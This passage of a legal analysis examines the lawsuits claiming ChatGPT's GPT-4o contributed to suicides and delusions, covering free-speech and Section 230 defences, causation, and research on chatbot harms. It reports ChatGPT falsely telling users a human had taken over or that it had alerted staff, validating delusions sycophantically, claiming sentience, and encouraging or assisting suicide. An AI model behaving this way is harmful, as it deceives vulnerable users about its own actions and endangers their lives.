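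*Garcia* is therefore one federal trial judge's view of Florida law, on allegations that she had to assume were true. Schulman may find it persuasive, especially since Kuhl and Gonzalez Rogers were not dealing with chatbots, but he does not have to follow it. The settlement does not show who would have won.

### The free speech defence

The First Amendment limits the government's power over speech, including a court's power to award damages for it. OpenAI's closest California precedent is *McCollum v. CBS*, which concerned an Ozzy Osbourne song and a listener's suicide. Besides ruling on intent and duty of care, Justice Croskey held that the First Amendment protected the song. The family could overcome that protection only by showing that the defendants had "directed and intended" the music to cause listeners' imminent suicide, and that it was likely to do so.

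That rule would make the ChatGPT cases much harder to win if it applied to them. The families could prove that a death was imminent on Shamblin's last night, and perhaps that ChatGPT's encouragement was likely to contribute to it. They would struggle to prove that OpenAI intended anyone to die. Their negligence and product claims do not require proof of intent, but a full First Amendment defence would require it for every claim based on the content of ChatGPT's replies. Brooks and the other two survivors could fare worse still, because encouraging a delusion is even further from inciting an imminent death.

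OpenAI could also cite *Estate of B.H. v. Netflix* (2022), in which a family blamed a suicide on a drama series. The family said they were suing over Netflix's recommendation system, which had allegedly pushed the series to vulnerable children. Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case because the alleged harm plainly came from the content of the series. She later let parts of the social media litigation go ahead, so she accepts some complaints about design, but not every complaint about content that is presented as one.

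The plaintiffs can answer with *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and the race caused a crash that killed a man. The California Supreme Court held the station liable. Justice Mosk wrote that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". Croskey thought Osbourne's record was different because the station had urged its listeners on in live broadcasts. ChatGPT is much more like the station in that respect.

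### The right to receive what a chatbot writes

ChatGPT's words may be protected even though a chatbot has no constitutional rights, because its users may have a right to receive them. Character.AI made this argument about its own chatbot in *Garcia*. The US Supreme Court recognised a similar right in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a restriction on political mail from abroad without having to decide whether the foreign senders had rights of their own.

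Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. But she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", and criticised the defendants for failing to explain why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. The plaintiffs' lawyers made the ruling sound more final than it was in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), which says the outputs "are not protected speech". The Star's *US judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* (2025), an Associated Press report, more accurately adds "at least for now".

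The plaintiffs would be unwise to rely on this part of *Garcia*. If a language model's output were never speech, a state could ban chatbots from criticising its governor, and few judges would be comfortable with that. People also use ChatGPT to read about medicine, law and politics, and the answers are as useful to them as if a person had written them.

The plaintiffs would be safer accepting that the First Amendment covers much of what ChatGPT writes and arguing that some words can still lead to liability. Courts allow damages for fraud and defamation, for example. On suicide, the most useful comparison is *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), about a Minnesota man who posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. Minnesota's highest court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising a suicide but upheld its ban on assisting one, which could include giving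 instructions.

That distinction would help the families of Amaurie Lacey and Joshua Enneking more than it would help the Shamblins. The Lacey and Enneking families allege that ChatGPT gave instructions, while the Shamblins' evidence is of encouragement, which the Minnesota court protected. A better precedent for the Shamblins is the Massachusetts decision upholding Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction, in which the judges rejected her free speech defence even though she had used only words. Neither decision binds a California judge.

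### Whether the suits attack words or design

The plaintiffs' main answer to the free speech defence is that they are suing over how OpenAI designed ChatGPT. Judge Kuhl accepted a version of this argument in 2023. She compared the features of social media to the paper in a book of Shakespeare's sonnets, and the posts to the sonnets. Endless scrolling could allegedly addict a child whatever the child was watching, so a court could penalise that feature without penalising any particular message.

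ChatGPT is a harder case because its main function is to write. If ChatGPT had told Brooks on the first day that his theory was wrong, he would probably have gone back to his recruiting business, even if OpenAI had kept persistent memory and unlimited conversations. By his own account, the damage came from what ChatGPT told him, so his lawyers cannot simply repeat Kuhl's comparison.

The plaintiffs have a stronger argument about ChatGPT's false statements about itself. It told Shamblin that a human was taking over, and told Brooks that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI's staff. The First Amendment gives companies little protection for misleading customers about what their own services are doing. OpenAI could reply that nobody there wrote or approved the statements. But a judge could still hold the company responsible for them without threatening anyone's right to read about subjects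 such as mathematics or death.

California procedure also helps the plaintiffs at this stage, because a defendant cannot use a demurrer to remove part of a claim. Kuhl therefore let the whole negligence claim continue once she found some allegations that the First Amendment did not bar, even though others might have been about content. If each ChatGPT plaintiff can identify one harmful feature that a judge can separate from the words, such as the lack of a way to transfer a conversation to a human, the claim that rests on it should survive. OpenAI could then ask the judge to strike the other allegations, or raise the issue again before the jury decides.

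The orders that the plaintiffs want raise a separate free-speech problem. Character.AI complained in *Garcia* of "sweeping relief that would restrict the public's right to receive protected speech", and OpenAI could make the same objection to an order banning false and misleading advice from ChatGPT. A damages award to one family, or an order to fix the false handover message, would restrict far less speech.

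OpenAI seems to have raised the First Amendment in at least one case, a federal suit in Florida over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow has told the court that the company cannot use free speech as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No report describes OpenAI making the argument in the coordinated proceeding, though the petitioners there expected it to.

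### Section 230

Section 230 provides that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information provided by "another information content provider". If someone posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the person who posted it but usually not Facebook. Congress passed the law in 1996, partly because a New York court had ruled that a service that deleted some offensive posts was the publisher of the posts it left up.

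The important word for OpenAI is "another". The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. OpenAI trained GPT-4o, and GPT-4o generated the replies. No outside author had posted the words Hannah Madden received from ChatGPT, "You're not building debt. You're building alignment". News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026) describes a complaint in which relatives of a victim of the Florida State shooting make essentially this argument. They contend that OpenAI created the model and runs it as an active product, not a passive platform.

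OpenAI's best counter-argument is that a language model rearranges what other people have written. GPT-4o learned from an enormous amount of text by outside authors and responds to whatever the user types. Section 230 also covers makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or "reorganize" it, which sounds a little like ChatGPT. The argument would be most plausible if Lacey's lawyers relied on a reply that closely followed an existing web page about a method of suicide. It is much less plausible for the affectionate messages to Shamblin or the praise for Brooks's mathematics.

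Even for Lacey, OpenAI would have trouble with the words "in part". The passage about software helps define who can use Section 230, but OpenAI must still show that someone else provided the information. In *Hardin v. PDX* (2014), a woman who went blind after taking a drug sued the maker of pharmacy software that had shortened the drug's warning leaflet and left out its most serious warning. A California appeal court held that Section 230 did not bar the suit, because she was complaining about what the software did to the manufacturer's text. ChatGPT changes its sources far more than that, and Schulman has to take *Hardin* into account.

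Many lawyers think the Section 230 defence would fail. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* calls success "highly unlikely", and the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, reports that the defence does not apply to AI companies in wrongful death cases. That is too strong, because no appeal court seems to have settled the point. Altman told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for AI. The plaintiffs will probably quote him, but his opinion doesn't change what the statute means.

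It is unclear whether OpenAI intends to rely on Section 230. An automated summary of its answer in the Raine case lists the law among the company's defences, but defendants often list every defence they might want later. There is no report that OpenAI has argued the point before a judge in the coordinated proceeding. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit.

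One reason for OpenAI to hold back is that Section 230 is hard to combine with some versions of the free speech defence. If the company claims ChatGPT's replies as its own expression, it will struggle to argue that someone else provided them. It can avoid this contradiction by relying only on its users' right to receive the replies, as Character.AI did.

### Recent rulings and whom they bind

Schulman has made no reported decision on any of these questions. The closest rulings come from the federal Lyons case and the social media litigation. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) covers the first of them, which came the day before the plaintiffs filed the seven suits. *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* and *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (both Bloomberg Law, 2026) cover the two from February.

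| Date | Court and case | Result | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Los Angeles County Superior Court, social media cases | Judge rejected Section 230 defence and sent three cases to trial | The parties |
| 9 February 2026 | Federal trial court, Oakland, Kentucky school district's suit | Judge refused to dismiss the claims before trial | The parties |
| 18 February 2026 | Santa Clara County Superior Court, California's suit against TikTok | Judge tentatively rejected Section 230 defence | Nobody until final, then the parties |
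| 25 March 2026 | Los Angeles County Superior Court, *K.G.M. v. Meta* | Jury found for the plaintiff | The parties, subject to appeal |
| 13 April 2026 | Federal trial court, San Francisco, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* | Judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit | The parties |
| 10 August 2026 | Ninth Circuit, *California v. Meta* | Companies cannot appeal at once when a judge rejects their Section 230 defence | Federal trial courts in the western states |

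*Lyons*, the suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, is the only one of these cases about ChatGPT, but it decided the least. OpenAI had relied on *Colorado River*, a 1976 Supreme Court case that lets a federal judge defer to a similar state case only in "exceptional" circumstances, the Daily Journal reports. Judge Seeborg did not rule on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its replies are protected. Because the estate is suing for strict liability, he may later have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. He would then have to predict how the California Supreme Court would rule, and Schulman could disagree with him.

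The Ninth Circuit's August decision in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) has the widest effect. Meta argued that Section 230 gave it immunity from being sued at all, and that it could therefore appeal before trial. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the court, held that the law provides only a defence to liability, which an appeal court can review after the final judgment. The Tech Justice Law Project joined a brief in the case as an outside party, and lawyers from Edelson represented a group of states that did the same.

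If OpenAI raises Section 230 in *Lyons* and loses, it will ordinarily have to go through discovery and perhaps a trial before it can appeal. Schulman does not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, but OpenAI would be in much the same position under state procedure, because a defendant who loses a demurrer in California has no right to an immediate appeal. The defendant can only ask a higher court to step in early, and higher courts rarely do.

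## Whether ChatGPT caused the harm

If the claims survive those legal arguments, the plaintiffs will still have to prove that ChatGPT caused the harm. Their lawyers treat this as already clear. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* describes the four deaths as suicides "at the inducement of" GPT-4o and the survivors' delusional disorders as "induced by the same product".

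That claim combines two questions, which lawyers call general and specific causation, and a plaintiff has to win on both. The general question is whether a chatbot can cause or worsen delusions or suicidal thinking in anyone. In the petition that led to the San Francisco Superior Court's order, the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that chatbots such as ChatGPT "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". The specific question is whether ChatGPT did this to Jacob Irwin, for example, or whether he would have become ill that May anyway. Studies of many people can help answer the general question, but the specific one depends mostly on one person's chats, medical records and circumstances.

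### The substantial factor test

California judges usually explain the substantial factor test to juries in the words of the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025). Jurors decide whether a reasonable person would see the defendant's conduct as one of the causes of the harm, and more than a trivial one. The judge can add that conduct doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it.

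The lawyers will probably argue most about that last sentence. To apply it, jurors would have to imagine how Zane Shamblin's last night would have gone with a safer version of GPT-4o (for a design claim) or with the same GPT-4o plus an adequate warning (for a warning claim). OpenAI therefore can't win on causation just by showing that Shamblin was better off with ChatGPT than with nobody to talk to.

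OpenAI could also argue that a person determined to die would have done so whatever ChatGPT replied. Research on suicide gives this only limited support. In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden traced 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge and found that about 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes. Interrupting a suicide attempt can evidently save a life, though a message on a screen is a much weaker interruption than a police officer.

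The question is different in the case of Amaurie Lacey, whose family alleges that ChatGPT gave him instructions. He might have found the same information with a search engine. Jurors would have to decide whether he would have kept looking that evening if ChatGPT had refused and urged him to call someone.

The plaintiffs need only show that causation is more likely than not. *What an expert needs to know to testify on causation*, a guide by plaintiffs' lawyers in Plaintiff Magazine, equates this with 51 per cent confidence. Under the council's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a second cause does not excuse a careless defendant. Depression, alcohol and unemployment could all have contributed to Shamblin's death without relieving OpenAI of responsibility. That instruction covers negligence, and judges adapt it for product claims.

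### Suicide as a break in the chain of causation

The families of the dead face an extra difficulty, because courts long treated suicide as an independent act that cut off everyone else's liability. The main California precedent is *Tate v. Canonica*, a 1960 Court of Appeal decision. Justin Tate's widow and children had sued several people, alleging that they threatened and humiliated him until he killed himself. Justice Duniway thought courts had inherited the old rule from the time when English law punished suicide as a crime. He replaced it with two new rules.

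If the defendants intended to cause serious suffering, the family needs to show only that the suffering was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if nobody could have foreseen the death. If the defendants were negligent, the family must show that their negligence caused a mental illness which produced "an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide". If the person could still have decided against suicide, it was an independent act and the defendants are not liable.

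The first rule is of little use here, since there is no sign that OpenAI wanted its users to suffer. The second could defeat the negligence claims of the families with the most disturbing chats. Shamblin talked and joked with ChatGPT for more than four hours and had written a note. Joshua Enneking described a plan and carried it out in stages. OpenAI would present both men's actions as evidence of self-control. It could cite *Corales v. Bennett* (2009), in which the Ninth Circuit applied Duniway's rule to a 14-year-old who died by suicide after a school official threatened him with punishment. The court ruled against his family, partly because his note suggested he had had time to reflect.

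Joe Ceccanti's case fits the rule better, because he had been so ill that he did not recognise his wife. But she would have to show that ChatGPT had put him in that state and that he was still in it when he died.

The families have ways around the rule. Duniway wrote that a person may know what he is doing and still be unable to resist the impulse to kill himself. He relied partly on a pension case about a man who died by suicide about nine years after an injury and had mostly behaved rationally in between. A psychiatrist could testify that Shamblin's calm tone proves little about whether he could have stopped himself. The jury might then have to decide, as in the California Court of Appeal's *Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co.* (1978), where jurors heard an instruction that closely followed Duniway's wording.

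Duniway also did not decide whether a negligent defendant might be liable for a voluntary suicide that was reasonably foreseeable. The Shamblins should press this point, because few results are easier to foresee than the suicide of someone who has announced it and received encouragement. *Tate* was not a product case, so Judge Schulman would also have to decide whether the negligence rule limits strict liability at all.

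None of this affects Irwin, Hannah Madden or Allan Brooks, who are suing over their own injuries.

### The limited duty to prevent a suicide

In another exception Duniway noted, courts did not let a hospital escape liability by pointing to the patient's own act if it had a duty to guard that patient. The families would like courts to treat OpenAI similarly, but the California Supreme Court's decision in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) makes that hard.

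Kenneth Nally died by suicide in 1979, aged 24, after receiving counselling from pastors at a large Protestant church in Los Angeles County. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist, but Chief Justice Lucas held that counsellors who are not therapists have no such duty. California courts had required defendants to prevent a foreseeable suicide only if they had a special relationship with the person, such as a hospital's with a patient in its care. The justices divided five to two on whether the pastors had a duty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit Blaming Suicide on Clergy Malpractice Killed*.

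OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is at most an untrained counsellor with no control over the user's surroundings. This argument is strong against the claim that OpenAI should have alerted somebody, which is central to Enneking's case. It is much weaker against claims that ChatGPT actively made things worse by encouraging Shamblin or instructing Lacey. The pastors had urged Nally to see doctors. Lucas also wanted to avoid discouraging "voluntary, noncommercial and noncustodial relationships", but OpenAI runs ChatGPT as a business.

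In *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, Lucas thought the connection between the pastors' conduct and Nally's death was "tenuous at best". Five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined Nally in his last weeks, and his parents had rejected advice to have him committed. Even the two justices who thought the church owed Nally a duty agreed, in their separate opinion, that it had not legally caused his death. Ceccanti's case is the most similar of the seven, since a health centre had released him before he died.

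### Earlier mental illness and missing diagnoses

The lawyers say that Irwin and Brooks had no history of mental illness. If so, this removes the most obvious rival explanation for what happened to them and makes damages simpler to assess, because under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3927. Aggravation of Preexisting Condition or Disability* (2025) a plaintiff can't recover for a condition that existed before the defendant's conduct.

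But the plaintiffs can win without it. Under the same instruction, a defendant who makes an existing condition worse must pay for the worsening. The council's *CACI No. 3928. Unusually Susceptible Plaintiff* (2025) also requires jurors to award full compensation for the harm the defendant caused, even if a healthy person would not have suffered it. Lawyers call this taking the victim as you find him. If Enneking could have survived his depression but ChatGPT made it fatal, his earlier suicidal thoughts do not excuse OpenAI from compensating his mother for his death.

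This rule concerns the extent of the harm, and the plaintiff must first prove causation. A long psychiatric history, as in Michael Lines's later suit, makes causation harder to prove, even if it also makes the danger easier to foresee.

A missing diagnosis is also weak evidence that someone was healthy. In 2018 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that 54 per cent of people who died by suicide in 27 states had no known mental health condition. Many presumably had one that no doctor had recorded. Nobody who has a first psychotic episode has a known history of psychosis, so Irwin's lack of an earlier diagnosis would be expected whether or not ChatGPT caused his illness.

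Relatives' accounts of harm from chatbots can leave out a person's psychiatric history. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. Of the 95 people writing about themselves, 52 mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with only eight of the 90 relatives, friends and others writing about somebody else. The form for relatives had no question about earlier diagnoses, which probably explains much of the gap. Families who tell a lawyer or a journalist about a dead son may also leave out his psychiatric history because nobody asks about it, or because they never knew it.

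### Case reports and medical records

Doctors have begun to publish case reports, and the order of events differs between them. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital with grandiose delusions after a week without sleep. Her parents found that she had sent thousands of messages to a chatbot over the previous three months, and that it had suggested she had supernatural powers. That sequence supports the plaintiffs' theory, but she also had a fever and a fast heartbeat, so her doctors had to investigate physical causes.

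In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old who believed that online media contained coded messages for him. He started spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and given him medication. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) attribute the mania of a man in his thirties to drugs. The chatbot had backed up his delusions and contradicted medical advice, so it may have made him harder to treat without having made him ill.

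*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* reviews such cases and describes a common path, in which the user starts with practical tasks, moves on to personal questions and then enters a loop where the chatbot's agreement strengthens the user's belief. This closely resembles the accounts of Irwin, Brooks and Ceccanti. But the review drew the pattern from media reports, and reporters have covered these same plaintiffs, so a judge should not treat the resemblance as independent confirmation.

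Some of the reviews contain less evidence than their tables suggest. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists a letter by experts as "Case 21" and another review as "Case 22". Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*. They propose, as a provisional mechanism, that a user's vulnerabilities interact with chatbots' sycophancy and false statements. If they are right, it is often a mistake to ask whether the illness or the chatbot was responsible, because neither would have been enough alone. California's test for causation can accommodate harm that has more than one cause.

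Medical records are a less selective source. Danish researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The notes of 126 patients contained one of these words. The researchers judged that chatbots might have harmed 38 of them, including 11 with delusions and six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for example to understand their symptoms or relieve loneliness.

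Thirty-eight in 54,000 is about seven in 10,000, but this does not measure the rate of harm, because nobody had routinely asked the patients about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, suspects that many more cases went unnoticed, but says a causal link is difficult to prove. All the patients were already in contact with psychiatric services, so the study is better evidence on whether chatbots worsen illness than on whether they cause it. The records end in June 2025, only two months after OpenAI expanded persistent memory.

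### Chat logs and reports from people who were harmed

Morrin and colleagues studied 185 reports to see what kinds of harm people were describing. Pairs of clinicians read each report and identified delusions in 102, of which 50 described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious. Of the 185 reports, about 68 per cent concerned ChatGPT, four described a suicide, and 45 per cent suggested a first episode of mental illness.

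That last figure is uncertain because the raters often disagreed about which reports described a first illness. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Everyone in the sample had chosen to report harm to a support group, whose chief executive is one of the paper's authors. Two other authors have received OpenAI funding for separate research. Morrin and colleagues present the results as an early warning, not as evidence of cause.

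The finding of most interest to the plaintiffs is that, in the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025, just after OpenAI expanded persistent memory and released its most sycophantic update. But ChatGPT was also gaining users quickly, and the support group began collecting reports in August, when people remembered recent events best. Later cases may be missing because people often need months to recognise what happened.

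*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined chat logs, rather than recollections, from 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 features, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and used another language model to identify them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human reviewers 78 per cent of the time.

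The chatbots were sycophantic in at least 70 per cent of their messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21 per cent. The researchers hand-checked every message the model had flagged as suicidal and confirmed 69. After such messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 per cent of cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10 per cent. This is good evidence that the behaviour the families describe also occurred in other people's chats. But the participants are anonymous and some had already spoken to journalists, so they could include one or more of the November plaintiffs.

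The researchers can't estimate from these logs how often chatbots do this, because they left out logs with no sign of delusions. They also had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. In *DelusionEval* (2026), some of the same researchers write that existing collections of ordinary chats do not capture the long, emotional conversations of vulnerable people. A comparison with healthy heavy users would be very useful to a court, because if chatbots flatter them just as much, sycophancy alone can't explain who becomes ill, although it might still be one of the necessary causes.

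Moore and colleagues also found that conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The plaintiffs could cite this to support their claim that affection keeps people talking. But the researchers point out that people who are already deeply involved could be prompting the affection.

### What the experiments add

Experiments that randomly assign people to different conditions can separate cause from effect. The most relevant one on emotional use came from OpenAI and MIT in March 2025. For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but less emotional dependence.

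The trial is weak evidence for either side. Its most commonly quoted result is that the heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on ChatGPT and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so that result did not come from the random assignment. Lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The trial also had no comparison group without ChatGPT, and the researchers did not measure delusions or suicidal thinking.

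The experiments on sycophancy are better evidence of cause. In a study published in *Science* in 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues, whose work the plaintiffs' lawyers cite, had more than 1,600 people consider personal conflicts with the help of an AI. People who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues found in tests with 3,285 people that short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made their political views more extreme and more certain. A chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect.

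Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory using evidence. OpenAI could cite this finding as a benefit of chatbots, but the finding helps the plaintiffs at least as much because it suggests that a chatbot designed to disagree might have helped Brooks.

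There is some evidence that chatbots can treat distress. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with an AI chatbot than those on a waiting list did. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, since almost any attention helps. Østergaard says he is unimpressed by the trials so far. Unlike GPT-4o, the chatbot in the trial was built by researchers for therapy.

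Becoming surer of an opinion about a quarrel is very different from developing a psychotic illness. No ethics committee would approve an experiment that tried to make volunteers delusional by flattering them, so a jury will never see a direct test of the plaintiffs' central claim. There is already a fairly strong case that chatbots in general can reinforce and worsen delusions, because the experiments show that agreement strengthens beliefs and the logs show chatbots agreeing with delusions. It is plausible that chatbots can also cause psychosis in a previously healthy person, but much less evidence supports this. There is even less evidence on suicide, and it consists mainly of individual chats.

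### Reverse causation and base rates

Heavy use of a chatbot can be a result of distress as well as a cause. Companionship was the most common reason for use in the Human Line Project reports, and a person who is withdrawing from friends has more time to fill. Mania makes people talk more, and psychotic delusions often involve whatever technology is available. In 1919, a psychiatrist described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. But even if someone turns to ChatGPT because he is already unwell, its replies may make him worse.

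The sheer number of users creates another difficulty, as a calculation with the petition's figure of 67.7 million weekly users in the United States shows. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. Suppose that ChatGPT had no effect at all and that its users were otherwise like everybody else. The expected number of suicides among them in a year would be:

67,700,000 × 14 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 9,500

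That is about 180 a week. The same calculation works for psychosis. A 2019 analysis of studies from many countries found about 27 new cases of psychotic disorders per 100,000 people a year, which gives roughly 18,000 a year among American users, or 350 a week. Some of these people would have talked to ChatGPT about their despair or what they believed they had discovered, because they talked to it about everything. Lawyers looking for clients could find seven of them, or 33, even if ChatGPT were harmless.

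If ChatGPT raised both risks by 1 per cent, there would be about 95 more suicides and 180 more cases of psychosis a year. Nobody would see this in national statistics, because nearly 50,000 Americans die by suicide each year and the total often changes by more than 95 from year to year. Yet 95 deaths is almost three times the number of cases in the coordinated proceeding. A flat national suicide rate therefore wouldn't show that ChatGPT is safe.

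A 1 per cent increase would not prove any family's case either. The chance that ChatGPT had caused a randomly chosen user's suicide would be only about 1 in 100. For statistics alone to make causation more likely than not, ChatGPT would have to more than double the risk. The Ninth Circuit required such a doubling in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), when it applied California law to claims that a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects. Nobody has measured ChatGPT's effect on the risk, so the plaintiffs will have to show how their cases differ from a randomly chosen one.

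Talking about suicide in general terms does little to distinguish the users who died from other users. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15 per cent of users express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in a given week, a figure psychiatrists repeat in *The Parallel Consultation*. In the United States that would be about 100,000 people. Even if all 180 suicides expected that week came from this group, only about one in 560 people in it would die that week. What Shamblin and Enneking wrote on their last nights was far more specific, and so were ChatGPT's replies to Shamblin.

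OpenAI could help establish whether ChatGPT causes such harm in general. Moore and colleagues want AI companies to share anonymous data on harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers. OpenAI also created something like an experiment when it expanded ChatGPT's persistent memory in the United States in April 2025, before doing so in Europe. Researchers with access to its records could check whether signs of mania or delusion rose in one place and not the other.

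### Evidence that could settle an individual case

In a trial, a psychiatrist would probably consider the possible causes of a person's illness and explain which the evidence supports. The psychiatrist does not have to rule out every other conceivable cause. A California appeal court held this in *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015), where a doctor had blamed a diabetes drug for a man's bladder cancer. But the psychiatrist's opinion has to rest on records, and the most useful records differ from case to case.

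| Person | Main rival explanation | Records that would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin | Depression and worry about work | Medical notes from 2024; logs from the other chatbot site |
| Amaurie Lacey | Earlier depression; information available elsewhere | Any deleted chats OpenAI still has; his search history |
| Joshua Enneking | Suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT | His first chats; any earlier treatment notes |
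| Joe Ceccanti | An illness that continued without ChatGPT | Hospital records and dated chats |
| Jacob Irwin | Mania or psychosis that began independently | Sleep and message times from April and May 2025; later diagnoses |
| Hannah Madden | Unknown, because her history is not public | Her psychiatric admission records |
| Allan Brooks | A mistaken belief without an illness | An assessment by an independent psychiatrist |

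The full log matters more than any excerpt because it shows who introduced an idea. Madden's case is much stronger if ChatGPT was the first to suggest that her friends were not real. If she had already told ChatGPT this, its agreement was harmful but did not start the delusion. The full log would also show how ChatGPT responded on ordinary days and whether she ignored good advice.

Timing could help to separate cause from effect. An expert could build a timeline of Irwin's hours of sleep, the number of messages he sent and ChatGPT's first extravagant praise. His phone probably recorded enough to estimate his sleep. If he stopped sleeping before the praise began, mania may well have driven the chats. If he slept normally through weeks of praise and then deteriorated, ChatGPT is a more likely cause.

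Doctors investigating a suspected side effect of a drug also ask whether the patient improved after stopping the drug and got worse after restarting it. Ceccanti's lawyers say he got worse after returning to ChatGPT but also had breakdowns after stopping. Irwin seems to have relapsed during two months away from it. Brooks gave up his theory soon after Gemini contradicted it, which suggests that ChatGPT's reassurance had sustained his belief. But this also means he may never have been psychotic, since psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that persists despite contrary evidence.

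Above all, each expert needs to know what the person was like before the heavy use began. School and work records, texts to friends and old medical notes are better evidence of this than relatives' memories, which grief and a lawsuit can affect. The early chats are also useful, because they were written before anyone had a reason to blame ChatGPT and give a more detailed account of life before an illness than psychiatrists usually get. Shamblin's go back to October 2023, and Irwin and Brooks had each used ChatGPT for about two years before their crises.

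## What OpenAI knew and whether a safer design was available

The plaintiffs' main factual claim is that OpenAI released GPT-4o early, despite internal warnings that it was, in the words of the Social Media Victims Law Center, "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". This claim combines two events almost a year apart. In May 2024, staff complained that OpenAI was rushing its safety tests, but those tests were about dangers such as bioweapons. The events of April 2025 are much better evidence for the plaintiffs, because staff warned that a new version of GPT-4o seemed wrong and OpenAI released it anyway.

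| Date | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | An employee finds that an OpenAI model sometimes gives harmful answers about suicide | Press report |
| May 2024 | Staff finish tests for catastrophic risks in one week; OpenAI launches GPT-4o | Press report, partly confirmed by OpenAI staff |
| May 2024 and February 2025 | OpenAI changes its written rules on self-harm | OpenAI documents; the Raines allege that the changes weakened the rules |
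| August 2024 | OpenAI warns that users may become dependent on GPT-4o | OpenAI document |
| March 2025 | Altman receives strange emails from users | Press report |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases a sycophantic update and withdraws it within days | OpenAI document and press report |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, which soon returns for paying users | OpenAI document and press report |
| September and October 2025 | OpenAI moves sensitive chats to safer models and updates GPT-5 | OpenAI documents |
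| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | OpenAI document |
| May 2026 | OpenAI adds alerts to a chosen contact and safety notes that carry over between chats | OpenAI documents |
| October 2026 | Eight states sue, claiming that OpenAI tested too little | Allegation |

### The hurried tests of May 2024

Most public information about the launch of GPT-4o comes from a Washington Post report of July 2024, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people told the newspaper that OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May and that some of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new set of tests to meet it. The company invited staff to a launch party before the tests had begun. A representative of the testing team agreed that the tests had taken only a week and that the timing was "squeezed", but thought a week was enough. The representative said OpenAI would have launched an earlier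 version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the results had been alarming. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners.

The one-week claim is therefore well supported. The Post did not report that Altman moved the date to get ahead of Google, so that remains an allegation.

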